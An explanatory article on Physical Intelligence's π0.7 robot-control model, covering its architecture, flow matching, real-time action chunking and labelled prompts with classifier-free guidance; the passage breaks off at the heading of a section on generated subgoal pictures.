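# π0.7: Physical Intelligence's robot model and the tasks it was not trained to do

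## What is π0.7, and what could earlier robot models not do?

π0.7 (read "pi zero point seven") is a neural network for controlling robots, which the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released on 16 April 2026. It takes in pictures from a robot's cameras and an instruction in words, and puts out movements of the arms and grippers. The same network runs several quite different robots, and with them it makes espresso, folds laundry and peels vegetables. The central claim of Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's announcement, is that the model also does jobs for which it had no training examples, by recombining skills that it picked up in other jobs. It has two showpieces. One is a robot that loads a sweet potato into an air fryer. The other is a pair of industrial arms that fold T-shirts, although nobody had recorded those arms folding any laundry.

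The company is not quite consistent about how strong this claim is. Its announcement mentions "first signs" and "early signs", while *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), the accompanying technical report, describes "strong signs". The air fryer result fits the cautious wording better. Given only a one-line instruction, the robot managed part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better once a person talked it through the steps.

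### Teaching a robot by hand

Most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses, where engineers know in advance which objects will turn up and where. Homes are harder for robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), which introduced an earlier model, notes that every home has different objects in different places, and that a robot may have to pick up an unfamiliar spoon from under a pile of dirty plates.

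Engineers usually teach a robot such a job by having a person do it through the robot. The person steers the arms remotely, which is called teleoperation, while a computer records the camera images, the joint positions and the person's commands. Each recorded attempt is called an episode. Engineers then train a network on many episodes to predict the person's next command from the images and joint positions at a given moment. After training, the network's predictions control the arms in place of the person's commands.

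Collecting data this way is slow. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, describes how Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had workers steer them through simple jobs more than 130,000 times over 17 months. Language models, by contrast, learn from text that people have already written for other reasons. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, thought robot data was unlikely to match the scale of that text in the near future.

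Small errors also compound when a robot learns by imitation, as Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) explains. If the gripper closes slightly off target, the scene looks a little different from anything in the recordings, so the model's next prediction is a little worse. That takes the robot further from the situations in its training data, and the errors grow until it drops the cup. A chatbot that only produces text suffers less from this because its small mistakes don't change the world it has to act in. According to the company, it is not hard to get a robot trained on demonstrations to succeed half the time, but very hard to get it to succeed every time.

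A vision-language-action model, or VLA, uses data from the web to make up for some of the missing robot data. Engineers start with a network that has already learned to answer questions about pictures, then train it further on robot episodes until it produces movements. Lee describes how this works in RT-2, the Google model that introduced the term VLA. The network receives a camera picture and a question asking what the robot should do to carry out an instruction. It outputs a string of numbers for the gripper's new position and angle and how far it should open. The arm moves a few inches, the network gets a new picture, and the cycle repeats, perhaps dozens of times for one simple job.

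In experiments on these models, an embodiment is a particular robot body, including its arms, grippers and cameras, and where the cameras sit. Moving a skill from one embodiment to another is hard because a longer or heavier arm may have to approach a shirt from a different side. A specialist is a model that engineers have fine-tuned, or trained further, for one task, unlike a general model, which they use for every task.

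Zero-shot means without any training example of the task, or of that task on that robot. For a zero-shot attempt at loading an air fryer, the training data contains no recordings of a robot doing so, but it may still include web pictures of air fryers or other recordings that show similar baskets.

Success rate is the share of attempts that the robot completes fully. For task progress, evaluators divide the job into points and average the share that the robot earns. If a robot clears ten dishes from a table and puts nine of them in the right bin, the attempt counts as a failure in the success rate but earns 90% for task progress. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour. A robot that folds 40 shirts properly in an hour and botches ten has a success rate of 80% and a throughput of 40, while a slower robot that folds 20 and botches none has a success rate of 100% and a throughput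 of 20.

### Recombining skills

Compositional generalization means solving a new task by combining skills learned separately in other tasks. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a language model that can translate English into French and can write JSON, a text format programs use to exchange data. The model can also produce a French translation in JSON, without special training on that combination.

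In a kitchen, for example, a robot that has learned to pull drawers open, pick up vegetables and set things down in containers could combine those skills to use an air fryer. It would pull out the basket, drop in a potato and push the basket shut. Combining skills is appealing mainly because people don't have to record new demonstrations for every chore. Thirty skills can form 27,000 sequences of three, and although most of those sequences make no sense, some are chores that no one has had to record.

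Earlier VLAs could also generalize, but more narrowly. Google's researchers once set a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, though she had not appeared in any robot recording. Lee recounts that Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2, remembered this as the moment when the approach clicked for the team. The destination was new to the robot, but it had picked up and put down objects many times in training. Brohan and colleagues wrote that web data widened the range of objects and instructions the robot could handle but brought no new motions.

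Ai and colleagues are harsher about the VLAs before π0.7. They say these models could not solve new tasks, and often struggled to follow even the instructions in their training data smoothly without fine-tuning for the specific task.

Brohan and colleagues suspected that the ability came less easily to robot models than to language models because the robot recordings they used did not contain enough different skills. If so, the remedy is to record more variety. But Ai and colleagues found that variety alone makes performance worse. Suppose one operator folds the sleeves in first, another starts by folding the shirt in half, and a third is slow and fumbles. A network trained to match all three, with nothing to tell them apart, tends toward an average of them, which is not a good way to fold a shirt even when the methods being averaged are good. If both groups are right, a robot model needs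 varied data but also performs worse because of it. π0.7 is an attempt to solve this problem by attaching to each recording a description of both the job and how it went.

π0.7 is less of a break from Physical Intelligence's older models than the announcement suggests. Ai and colleagues also tested the older models on robots that had no data for the task, and these models sometimes managed simple jobs. π0.6, the immediate predecessor, did well at putting a bag into a backpack with a small two-armed robot, although every recording of that job came from a larger robot. The older models fell behind π0.7 on cloth-handling and when the differences between the robots were bigger.

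### From RT-2 to π0.6

Google DeepMind introduced RT-2 in July 2023. Its designers divided each dimension of the gripper's motion into 256 steps, so that an action became a short series of whole numbers that the network could output in the same way as words. In about 6,000 trials, they found that RT-2 did roughly twice as well as the next best methods with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings. But the largest version, with 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), ran in a data center and chose only one to three actions per second, which was too slow for folding a shirt.

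Five researchers who worked on RT-2, Karol Hausman, Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn, Brian Ichter and Quan Vuong, founded Physical Intelligence in 2024 with Adnan Esmail of the defense company Anduril and the entrepreneur Lachy Groom. The company says on its website that its purpose is "a model that will control any robot to do any task". It mainly develops software and leaves building robots to others. This fits Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg's view that robotics has lacked intelligence more than hardware, which they put forward in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, an interview on the website of Sequoia Capital, one of the company's investors.

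Physical Intelligence released the code and weights (the trained parameters) of its first model, π0, in February 2025. The company's announcement *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) points to a public repository for π0 and π0.5, but offers access to its latest models through a hosted service, in beta since October 2026. Later that month, the company was in talks with investors at a valuation of about $20 billion, according to *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026).

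π0 appeared in October 2024 and dealt with RT-2's slowness. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, added a smaller network that turns the large one's reading of the scene into a run of 50 future movement commands at a time, so that a robot could act on up to 50 commands per second. They trained the model on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, covering 68 tasks and seven robot configurations, along with public data from other laboratories. That was enough for dexterous work such as folding laundry.

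For difficult jobs, however, π0 needed a second round of training on carefully chosen recordings, from 5 hours for the simplest to 100 or more for the hardest. In one test, the robot had to open a microwave, put a plastic container inside and close the door. The broad training data included no microwaves, so the team recorded new demonstrations of the job by teleoperation. With one hour of these, π0 clearly beat the rival methods, and with five hours it was about level with them. (Each result is an average over only ten trials.) π0.7 is supposed to make even the one hour of demonstrations unnecessary.

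In April 2025 the company had its next model, π0.5, put away dishes and tidy bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model's performance improved steadily as the number of different environments in that data grew, and with about 100 it came close to a version trained in the test homes themselves. The company also removed parts of the training data to see which mattered. In a test where the robot had to move unfamiliar kinds of objects into a drawer, the full model succeeded 94% of the time. The success rate fell to 74% without web data, which helped the robot recognize objects, and to 31% without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes.

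π0.5 did familiar chores in unfamiliar kitchens, but it was not a model for new tasks. Physical Intelligence wrote that the goal was "not to accomplish new skills or exhibit high dexterity".

π0.6 followed in November 2025 and was mostly an enlargement. The documentation of OpenTau, a software library with its own implementation of the model, lists a bigger vision-language network, a bigger network for movement, and camera pictures with twice the resolution in each direction. On the same day the company presented π∗0.6, a version that practices a job on the robot and learns from its own attempts and from a teleoperator's corrections. On the hardest tasks this practice more than doubled throughput. The price was generality, because the company fine-tuned and trained π∗0.6 separately for each job and so ended up with one specialist for espresso, another for boxes and another for laundry.

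A model that sees only the present moment has no record of whether it has already salted the soup. *MEM* (March 2026) gave π0.6 two kinds of memory: a short run of recent camera images, and a written summary of what has happened so far, which the system updates as it works. The summary saves computation, because a network that has to keep up with a moving arm could not process several minutes of video fast enough. With both kinds of memory, the company's robots could take on jobs longer than ten minutes. Ai and colleagues built π0.7 on this version of π0.6.

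## How does the model turn images and words into arm movements?

π0.7 consists of two networks. The larger one, the backbone, takes in the camera pictures and the text. Physical Intelligence started it from Gemma3, a Google vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. About 400 million of these belong to the vision encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers. The smaller network, the action expert, has 860 million parameters and turns the backbone's results into movement commands. Together they have about 5 billion parameters, roughly a tenth as many as the largest RT-2.

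In each control cycle, the two networks produce an action chunk, a run of 50 movement commands. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them, then switches to a newer chunk that accounts for what has happened since.

### What goes in

The robots have a camera facing forward and one on each wrist, and the mobile ones have another facing backward. The model takes up to six frames from each camera, one second apart. This arrangement comes from *MEM*, where the six frames are the current one and five earlier ones. The software scales every frame to 448 by 448 pixels.

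The backbone also gets the positions of the robot's joints at the same moments, and a prompt that names the task and describes how to do it. The prompt can include up to three artificial pictures of how the scene should look shortly afterwards.

All of this enters the backbone as tokens. A token is a list of numbers that represents a small piece of the input, such as a word or a patch of a picture. π0.6 represented the joint positions as text, which takes many tokens and would require a lot of computation for six sets of positions. π0.7 instead turns each set into a single token by multiplying it by a learned matrix.

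The company left out the earlier frames in 30% of the training examples, so the model also had to learn to act on the current picture alone. The company left out the rear view equally often.

### The last five seconds

Six frames from each of four cameras make 24 images. Processing them all in full in the backbone would delay the arms' next commands too much, so the memory encoder from *MEM* compresses the frames before they reach the rest of the backbone.

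An ordinary vision encoder cuts a picture into small square patches and processes them in a series of layers. In each layer, every patch takes in information from the other patches of the same picture through a mechanism called attention. In every fourth layer of the memory encoder, each patch also takes in information from the same patch in earlier frames. If the gripper now covers the handle of a mug, the patches at that spot can still carry information about the handle from two seconds ago.

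In its upper layers, the encoder discards the patches from earlier frames and passes on only those from the current frame. Any useful information from the earlier frames must be in the current patches by then. The backbone therefore receives the same number of image tokens whether the encoder is given six frames or one.

Handling space and time separately also saves computation. Suppose each picture has 1,000 patches. If every patch in six frames were compared with every other, a layer would need 6,000 × 6,000, or 36 million, comparisons. Comparing patches only within each frame takes 6 × 1,000 × 1,000, or 6 million. Comparing each patch with earlier patches in the same position adds 1,000 × 6 × 6, or 36,000. The total is about a sixth of the full 36 million.

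The encoder adds no new parameters to learn, because it reuses the existing ones to compare frames across time. It also adds a fixed signal for the age of each frame. This signal is zero for the current frame. With a single frame, the encoder does exactly what the original did, so the company could start from Gemma3's trained parameters without damaging them. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes another team's robot model, which uses the same design for the same reasons.

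Five seconds of memory is enough for the robot to notice that a grasp has just failed, but not to remember which cupboard it has already emptied. With further training on particular tasks, *MEM* extended the memory to 18 frames covering 54 seconds.

### From noise to a movement

The action expert uses a method called flow matching. It starts with 50 random commands, which would only make the arms twitch, and corrects them in five steps until they form a usable movement.

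To train the action expert, the software takes a recorded chunk *a* and a chunk of pure noise *ω*, and mixes them in a random proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

*x* = *τa* + (1 − *τ*)*ω*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is all noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the recorded movement. The action expert gets the mixture, the value of *τ* and the backbone's results. From these it has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recording, which is *a* − *ω*. Training adjusts its parameters to make the squared error small:

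‖*f*(*x*, *τ*, observations, prompt) − (*a* − *ω*)‖²

(Some of the company's papers define the direction the other way round, as *ω* − *a*, which only flips the sign.)

A working robot has no recording to aim for. The software starts from pure noise, and at each of five steps the action expert predicts a direction and the software adds a fifth of it. Suppose the right command for one joint is 0.5 and the random starting value is −1.5. The direction is then 2, so each step adds 0.4, taking the value through −1.1, −0.7, −0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5. In practice the predicted direction changes a little from step to step, because pure noise doesn't show which of several reasonable movements will come out.

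The method's main advantage is that the network can learn several possible movements without having to average them. If half the operators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, the network can produce either path, depending on the starting noise.

This helps with the problem of mixed recordings but doesn't solve it. If a third of the recordings are clumsy, roughly a third of the starting noise should lead to clumsy movements. Nothing in the noise favors the skilled operators, so π0.7 relies on its prompt to do that.

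### Protecting the backbone

Gemma3's parameters already hold a great deal of information about objects and words, while the action expert's parameters start out random. After each batch of training examples, the computer calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The software uses these values, called gradients, to adjust the parameters. If the two networks are trained together and gradients flow from the action expert into the Gemma3 backbone, the untrained expert's errors can damage what the backbone has already learned.

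Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that this had happened to π0. In one example, they told a robot to put a spoon in a bin, but it grabbed a piece of trash instead. They also tried training only the action expert and leaving the backbone's parameters unchanged. That version scored 0%, because a network trained on web pictures doesn't extract the information a robot needs to move its arms.

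Their solution, which they call knowledge insulation, stops gradients from passing between the two networks. The action expert can use the backbone's results but can't change how the backbone produces them. The backbone still has to learn about movement, so it has its own training task of predicting the recorded movement as a series of tokens, the way a language model predicts the next word.

For this exercise, the software has to turn movements into tokens. RT-2's method of dividing each dimension into 256 steps works poorly for fast control. A robot with two six-joint arms and two grippers needs 14 numbers per command, so a chunk of 50 commands would take 700 tokens. Neighboring commands are also nearly identical, so a network can get most tokens right by repeating the previous value.

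In *FAST*, Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a small network that had to predict a simple curve through four points. They kept the curve the same but increased the number of sampled values from 25 to 800. The errors grew steeply, until the network just copied the first value repeatedly.

Their alternative, FAST, compresses the movement first. It describes each joint's path over the chunk as a sum of slow and fast waves, using the same mathematics as JPEG. A smooth movement needs only a few slow waves, so most of the waves' sizes round to zero. A method from language models then replaces common runs of numbers with single tokens. The slow waves come first, so the network predicts the rough shape of a movement before its details.

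Generating FAST tokens would be too slow for controlling the robot, because the backbone has to produce them one after another. According to Driess and colleagues, an earlier model that worked this way took about 750 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card to produce one second of movement. π0.7 therefore uses the tokens only in training, and the action expert produces the robot's commands.

Insulation made training much faster. In a test where a robot cleared a table, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance. Learning two descriptions of every movement added about 20% to the computation, but the reduction in training steps saved much more than that.

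The evidence that insulation also makes robots better at tasks is more mixed. When a robot had to put household items in a drawer, the insulated model clearly beat all the others. On DROID, a public set of tabletop tasks, it scored 0.55 against 0.49 for π0, but each score had an uncertainty of 0.09, so the difference could be chance. A model without insulation could also follow instructions well if its training included enough pictures and text from outside robotics. Driess and colleagues concede that their model's grasp of instructions was "still far from perfect".

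### Which tokens can use which

Attention also connects the rest of the backbone and the action expert, but the designers restrict which tokens can use information from which others. Camera tokens can use all other camera tokens. Each text token can use the camera tokens and the text before it, but not the text after it. The 50 action tokens, one for each command in the chunk, can use one another and the backbone's results from the pictures, joint positions and prompt.

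The model can't use FAST tokens to predict action tokens, or the reverse. Both describe the same movement, so during training either network could otherwise copy the correct movement from the other's tokens, which wouldn't be available on a working robot.

In the main text of its technical report, Physical Intelligence places the artificial pictures before the words of the prompt, so the model can use the pictures when it processes the words. An appendix instead places them after the words. In either order, the action expert has access to both the pictures and the words.

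The backbone's tokens can't use the action tokens, so the backbone's results don't depend on the noise. This saves time because the backbone has to run only once per cycle, while the much smaller action expert runs five times.

### Moving while computing

On an Nvidia H100, a data-center chip, the simplest version of π0.7, with three cameras and neither memory nor artificial pictures, takes 38 milliseconds to produce a chunk. With both memory and artificial pictures, it can take up to 127 milliseconds. The robot's surroundings can change during that time, as Physical Intelligence points out in *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025). A delay that would only annoy a chatbot's user could make a robot spill hot coffee in someone's lap.

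The robot should start computing the next chunk of commands while it is still carrying out the current one, rather than finishing and then waiting. According to *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), pauses between chunks make the robot slow and also change how it moves, so that its situation no longer resembles the training recordings.

But the two chunks may not fit together. Suppose the old chunk takes the arm over an obstacle, and the new one, which starts from different noise, takes it underneath. By the time the new chunk is ready, the arm is already rising, and switching would jerk it downward. Averaging the two movements would make the jerk smaller but could steer the arm into the obstacle.

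Black, Galliker and Levine propose a solution called real-time chunking, which leaves unchanged the commands that the robot will carry out while the model computes the next chunk. The action expert must produce a new chunk that begins with those commands and continues them smoothly, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. If the arm is already going over an obstacle, the new chunk will normally continue over it too. With this method, robots running π0.5 could light a match despite delays of more than 300 milliseconds.

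The original version forced the new chunk to fit while the robot was running. This required extra calculations in every step of noise removal, which lengthened the delay the method was meant to handle. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) moved the work into training, and π0.7 uses this version. For each training example, the software picks a random delay, say seven steps. It gives the action expert the first seven recorded commands without noise and counts only the errors in the remaining 43. The action expert learns from this to continue a movement that has already begun.

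With π0.6, this reduced the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds. Robots built boxes and made espresso about as well as with the older version, and both versions were faster than waiting between chunks. In simulation, the new version did better with delays of two steps or more, and very slightly worse with shorter ones.

How long the movement lasts depends on how fast the robot carries out commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 per second (50 Hz), but the UR5e, the industrial arm that folded the T-shirts, carries out only 20.

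| | Robots at 50 Hz | UR5e at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| One command | 20 ms | 50 ms |
| Full chunk of 50 commands | 1 s | 2.5 s |
| 15 commands | 0.3 s | 0.75 s |
| 25 commands | 0.5 s | 1.25 s |
| Commands needed to cover 38 ms of computing | 2 | 1 |
| Commands needed to cover 127 ms of computing | 7 | 3 |
| Longest delay in training (12 commands) | 240 ms | 600 ms |

If a 50 Hz robot starts a new computation every 25 commands, the old chunk still has 25 commands left when the computation starts. Even with the slowest version of the model, which takes 127 milliseconds, the robot needs only seven of those commands to keep moving until the new chunk is ready. The model was trained with delays of up to 240 milliseconds, which leaves 113 milliseconds for other delays, such as sending pictures over a network.

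The robot's reactions are slower than these figures suggest. If a towel slips out of the gripper just after the cameras have taken their pictures, the next computation starts 25 commands later, and its results take effect seven commands after that. The robot therefore carries on as if it were still holding the towel for up to 32 commands, or 0.64 seconds. On the UR5e, the delay is up to 28 commands, or 1.4 seconds. Starting a new computation every 15 commands reduces these delays to 0.44 and 0.9 seconds. A robot with these reaction times can fold laundry but would be bad at catching a falling glass.

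π0.7's version of real-time chunking has its own weaknesses. Engineers have to decide beforehand which delays to include in training. This version also uses only the commands from the old chunk that the robot is certain to carry out, while the older version could also take account of later commands, giving less weight to those further ahead.

Researchers at Purdue University found another problem with real-time chunking. It can produce a narrower range of movements than the original model when the right action depends on more than the current situation (*Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment*, 2026). This may well matter for π0.7 because its recordings come from many operators with different habits, although its five seconds of memory should make up for some of the missing information.

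The model's commands are target positions, usually for the joints. In the last part of the cycle, a simple, conventional controller drives the motors toward them. If the model gives target positions for the grippers instead, ordinary software first calculates the joint angles needed to reach them.

### What is new since π0.6

Nearly all of this machinery predates π0.7. The version of π0.6 with memory already had the same Gemma3 backbone, an action expert of the same size, FAST tokens, knowledge insulation and the memory encoder. Physical Intelligence had also used the training-time version of real-time chunking in π∗0.6's espresso demonstration. The last big increase in size came between π0.5 and π0.6. The company gives 3 billion parameters for the backbone of a version of π0.5 and 300 million for its action expert.

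The main addition to the architecture is that π0.7 can take in pictures of how the scene should look next. The other changes are in the prompt text and training data. Physical Intelligence writes, "we do not aim to propose a new architecture or model design", and presents its contribution as a way to train such models on more varied data.

A bigger network therefore can't explain why π0.7 does better than π0.6. But the company changed the prompts and the training data at the same time, so comparing the two models can't show how much each change contributed.

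## What does the prompt tell the robot besides the task?

π0.7's prompt names the job and the next step in it. It also states how long the whole job should take, how well the robot should do it and what kind of commands the model should produce. Most of these additions are there because of the training data, which includes recordings of clumsy operators and of earlier models that sometimes failed. A network that imitates such a mixture without labels learns mixed behavior.

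### A bottle in the way

Suppose a bottle stands between the gripper and a cup. In 50 of 100 recordings the operator passes 10 cm to the left of the bottle (−10), and in the other 50, 10 cm to the right (+10). A simple network that has to predict a single number, with a penalty for the squared error, will settle on 0 and steer the gripper into the bottle, because the average penalty there is 10², or 100. Always going left would avoid the bottle, but the average penalty would be 200, because the prediction would be exactly right half the time and off by 20 the other half.

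Flow matching avoids this, because some of the starting noise leads to −10 and the rest to +10. But it doesn't favor the skilled operators, because the training penalty depends only on how far a prediction is from the recording, and a recorded collision counts as correct. If 30 of the 100 operators clipped the bottle, about 30% of the robot's attempts will clip it too. In a job with five such moments, if each is independent, the robot would get through all of them cleanly only 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the time.

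Kang, Shin and colleagues write in *Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (2026) that with ordinary imitation learning, users can't choose among the fast, slow, smooth and jerky movements in the training data.

The usual remedy is to throw out the bad recordings. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) cites an earlier study in which removing the worst demonstrations from a mixed set significantly improved the robot's performance. But someone has to sort the recordings for every task, and the bad ones also contain useful information, such as how a bottle wobbles or how to recover from a bad grasp. When Kang and colleagues trained a network on only the best tenth of the successful attempts, it completed its tasks less often than one trained on all of them with quality labels.

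Physical Intelligence keeps the bad recordings and labels them. If the prompt reads "Mistake: true" for the 30 collisions and "Mistake: false" for the 70 clean passes, the network can learn the two groups separately, and engineers can then ask for clean passes. This works even if some labels are wrong. If annotators overlook three of the collisions, 3 of the 73 recordings labeled clean contain a collision, so the collision rate should fall from 30% to about 4%. The labels don't determine whether the robot goes left or right, but either way works.

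### The sample prompt

Physical Intelligence gives a sample prompt for a robot that peels vegetables. The text comes with camera pictures and sometimes subgoal images, which show how the scene should soon look.

| Part of the prompt | Sample value | Where it comes from in training | Where it comes from on a working robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | A human annotator | The user |
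| Subtask | pick up the peeler | A written description of that part of the recording | A person or a high-level policy |
| Speed | 8000 | The length of the recording | A fixed number for each task |
| Quality | 5 | A human annotator's score | Always 5 |
| Mistake | false | A human annotator's label | Always false |
| Control mode | joint | The kind of command the model has to predict | The engineers' choice for the task |

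The task stays the same throughout a job, but the subtask changes as the robot works. During "clean the kitchen", for instance, the subtask might be "open the fridge door". The company labeled subtasks by dividing its recordings into segments and describing each one in detail. These labels also remove ambiguity about what to do first, since a robot in a messy kitchen could reasonably start with any of a dozen objects.

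π0.6 generated its own subtask before selecting a movement. With π0.7, a person can type or speak the subtask, or a separate network called the high-level policy can supply it.

The speed label is the length of the whole episode in control steps, so a higher number means a slower robot. Software rounds the length to the nearest 500, so any episode between 1,750 and 2,250 steps gets the label 2000. An episode of 8,000 steps takes 160 seconds on a robot that carries out 50 commands per second, and 400 seconds on the UR5e, which carries out 20 per second.

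In the sample prompt, the 160-second label covers the entire peeling job, even though the current subtask is only to pick up the peeler. The model has about five seconds of visual memory and no clock, so the label works more as a guide to pace than as a deadline.

Annotators score the quality of each episode from 1 to 5, but a single score covers the good and bad parts alike. If an operator drops the peeler once and then peels three carrots perfectly, a score of 3 applies to the perfect peeling too. The mistake label is more precise because it applies to a segment of the episode, such as a failed grasp or the robot doing the wrong subtask. Annotators mark these segments only coarsely, but the label should still let the model learn from a good recovery without also learning to drop the peeler.

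The labels overlap, since an operator who makes mistakes usually takes longer, but a computer can measure speed without anyone watching the recording.

The control mode is either "joint" or "ee" (end-effector, here the gripper), and it determines whether the model's target positions are for the joints or the gripper. The training data includes both, and the same numbers would send the arm to quite different places depending on the mode. This is probably why the company always includes this label in training, though it sometimes leaves out other parts of the prompt.

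Physical Intelligence had already used a form of quality label in π∗0.6, the version that practices a job on the robot. That model was given a line reading "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". A separate network with 670 million parameters estimated how many steps remained until the job was done. Software then labeled a movement positive if the robot did better than this estimate by more than a set threshold. In the first round of training, the company set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data counted as positive.

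An advantage label can change from moment to moment and doesn't need a person to annotate each movement, but it combines speed and success in a single yes or no. π0.7's sample prompt has no advantage label. Its separate labels cover longer stretches of time, but they let a person ask for a slow, careful attempt or a fast one.

### Leaving out parts of the prompt

The company also trained π0.7 on incomplete prompts. It removed all the episode metadata (the speed, quality and mistake labels) from 15% of the training examples. In the other 85%, it removed each label with a probability of 5%. If these removals are independent, all three labels are present in about 73% of the examples (0.85 × 0.95³), and one or two are missing in about 12%.

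A quarter of the examples include subgoal images. In 30% of those, the software removes the subtask text, because a picture of the next step can often replace a written description of it.

A model trained only on complete prompts might behave unpredictably when a part was missing. Because π0.7 is also trained on prompts with parts left out, engineers can run the same network with or without pictures, or with a task and no subtask. If they leave out the speed label, they should get roughly the mixture of speeds found in recordings that match the rest of the prompt.

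Because some prompts are incomplete, the network also learns to predict both how robots move in general and how they move in episodes with particular labels. While the robot is working, engineers can compare the two predictions and exaggerate the difference.

### Asking for a good attempt

On a working robot, the company always sets quality to 5 and mistake to false. For speed, it uses the 15th percentile of episode lengths for the task. If there are 100 recordings of the task, that is roughly the length of the 15th shortest, a faster pace than in about 85 of them.

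Asking for the fastest time would be risky because the shortest episodes may be ones in which the job happened to be easy or the operator gave up early. There are also few of them, so the model would have little to learn from. Asking for a speed that appears nowhere in the training data would be even riskier.

Experiments by Kang and colleagues suggest that labels can help a robot do slightly better than the demonstrations it learned from. They sorted successful attempts into four equal groups by a measured quality, such as speed or smoothness, and then asked for the top group. Some of the robot's attempts were better than the best demonstration. The researchers attribute this to the network's ability to combine the best parts of several good recordings, and to chance variation, which sometimes helps. To go much further, they had to add the robot's own successful attempts to the data, relabel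 all the recordings by measured quality and retrain the network. In their tests on real robots, they put the label into π0.5's prompt as text, an approach they compare to π0.7's.

The percentile rule doesn't work for a job that nobody has recorded, because such a job has no 15th percentile. Physical Intelligence writes that it includes the metadata for every task, so someone has to choose the number for a new job in another way, perhaps from similar jobs.

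### Exaggerating the labels

For dexterous tasks, the company can strengthen the effect of the metadata with a technique called classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans developed it for image generators in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). They trained a network to generate pictures of a given category, such as a breed of dog, but randomly left out the category in some training examples. To generate a picture, they calculated one prediction with the category and one without, then moved the first further away from the second.

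π0.7 does this in each of the five steps that turn noise into a movement. Physical Intelligence writes the formula with gradients of log-probabilities. In terms of the directions that the action expert predicts, it amounts to:

*v*(guided) = *v*(with labels) + *β* × [*v*(with labels) − *v*(without labels)]

Here *β* is the guidance weight, which the company sets to 1.3, 1.7 or 2.2. If the action expert predicts a direction of 2.0 for one joint with the labels and 1.8 without them, a weight of 1.3 gives a guided direction of 2.0 + 1.3 × (2.0 − 1.8), or 2.26. Guidance has no effect when the labels don't change the prediction.

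The effect is easier to see in probabilities. Guidance multiplies the probability of each movement by a factor that depends on how much the labels had already raised or lowered it:

*p*(guided) ∝ *p*(with labels) × [*p*(with labels) / *p*(without labels)]^*β*

In the bottle example, the robot clips the bottle in 30% of attempts without labels. Suppose the network follows the labels imperfectly, so asking for no mistakes only reduces this to 10%. The labels then make a collision a third as likely and raise the chance of a clean pass from 70% to 90%. With a weight of 1.3, the formula reduces collisions to about 2%. This figure is idealized, because the network only estimates these probabilities and the software takes only five steps.

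The guidance in π0.7 may be weaker than its formula implies. In the report on π∗0.6, Physical Intelligence starts the formula from the prediction without labels and adds *β* times the difference between the predictions with and without them, so a weight of 1 means no extra guidance. In π0.7's formula, that weight is 0. The π∗0.6 report recommends weights between 1.5 and 2.5, which is close to the range for π0.7, so the company may have kept the old definition in its software and printed a different one.

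| Guidance weight | Collisions under π0.7's printed formula | Collisions under π∗0.6's formula |
|---|---|---|
| Labels but no extra guidance | 10% | 10% |
| 1.3 | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| 1.7 | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| 2.2 | 0.6% | 2.2% |

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* that more guidance reliably improved performance on tasks that a network learned from a fixed set of recordings. But with π∗0.6, high guidance weights pushed movements toward the edge of what the model had learned, which could make the robot overly aggressive.

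Ho and Salimans illustrated why with three overlapping clusters of points, one for each category. As they increased the guidance, each cluster moved away from the others and shrank. In an image generator, this makes the images less varied. A robot can manage with less variety, since it only needs one good way past the bottle. But movements that differ as much as possible from bad ones aren't necessarily good. If bad attempts are mostly slow, strong guidance could make the robot rush.

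Guidance also requires the model to process two prompts instead of one. To save time, the company puts both into a single sequence as separate branches and blocks attention between them.

### Where text labels fall short

A text label has to pass through the backbone before it reaches the action expert, and its influence may weaken on the way. In *ALIGN*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that changing a label in the prompt could have only a weak effect on the predicted movement, so they fed the label directly into every layer of the action expert instead. They tested this on two tasks, with 100 ordinary recordings and 100 full of retries for each. Their robots stacked bowls in 90% of 30 attempts, compared with 57% for the best earlier method they tried, and hung up a key in 57%, compared with 33%.

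Wang and colleagues also changed how the labels were assigned, which may account for part of that gain. But the direct route still worked best when they kept the labels the same and varied only how the network received them. Their comparison used a single positive or negative label like π∗0.6's, so it doesn't show how strongly π0.7 responds to its fuller prompt. Guidance could make up for some of the weakness by amplifying the label's effect.

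Labels may not make every bad recording useful. When Kang and colleagues added failed attempts to their data and labeled them as low quality, performance got worse. π0.7's training data also includes failures, but that data is far larger than theirs and has more detailed labels.

Physical Intelligence compares its approach to prompt expansion in image and video generation, where software first turns a short request into a detailed description. "A dog on a beach" might become a paragraph about the breed, the light and the camera angle. A more detailed description leaves the generator less to fill in from the mixture of pictures it was trained on. But the company argues that longer captions aren't enough for robots, because some of what matters, such as the look of a neatly folded T-shirt, is hard to put into words and much easier to show in a picture.

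## How do generated pictures of the next step guide the robot?

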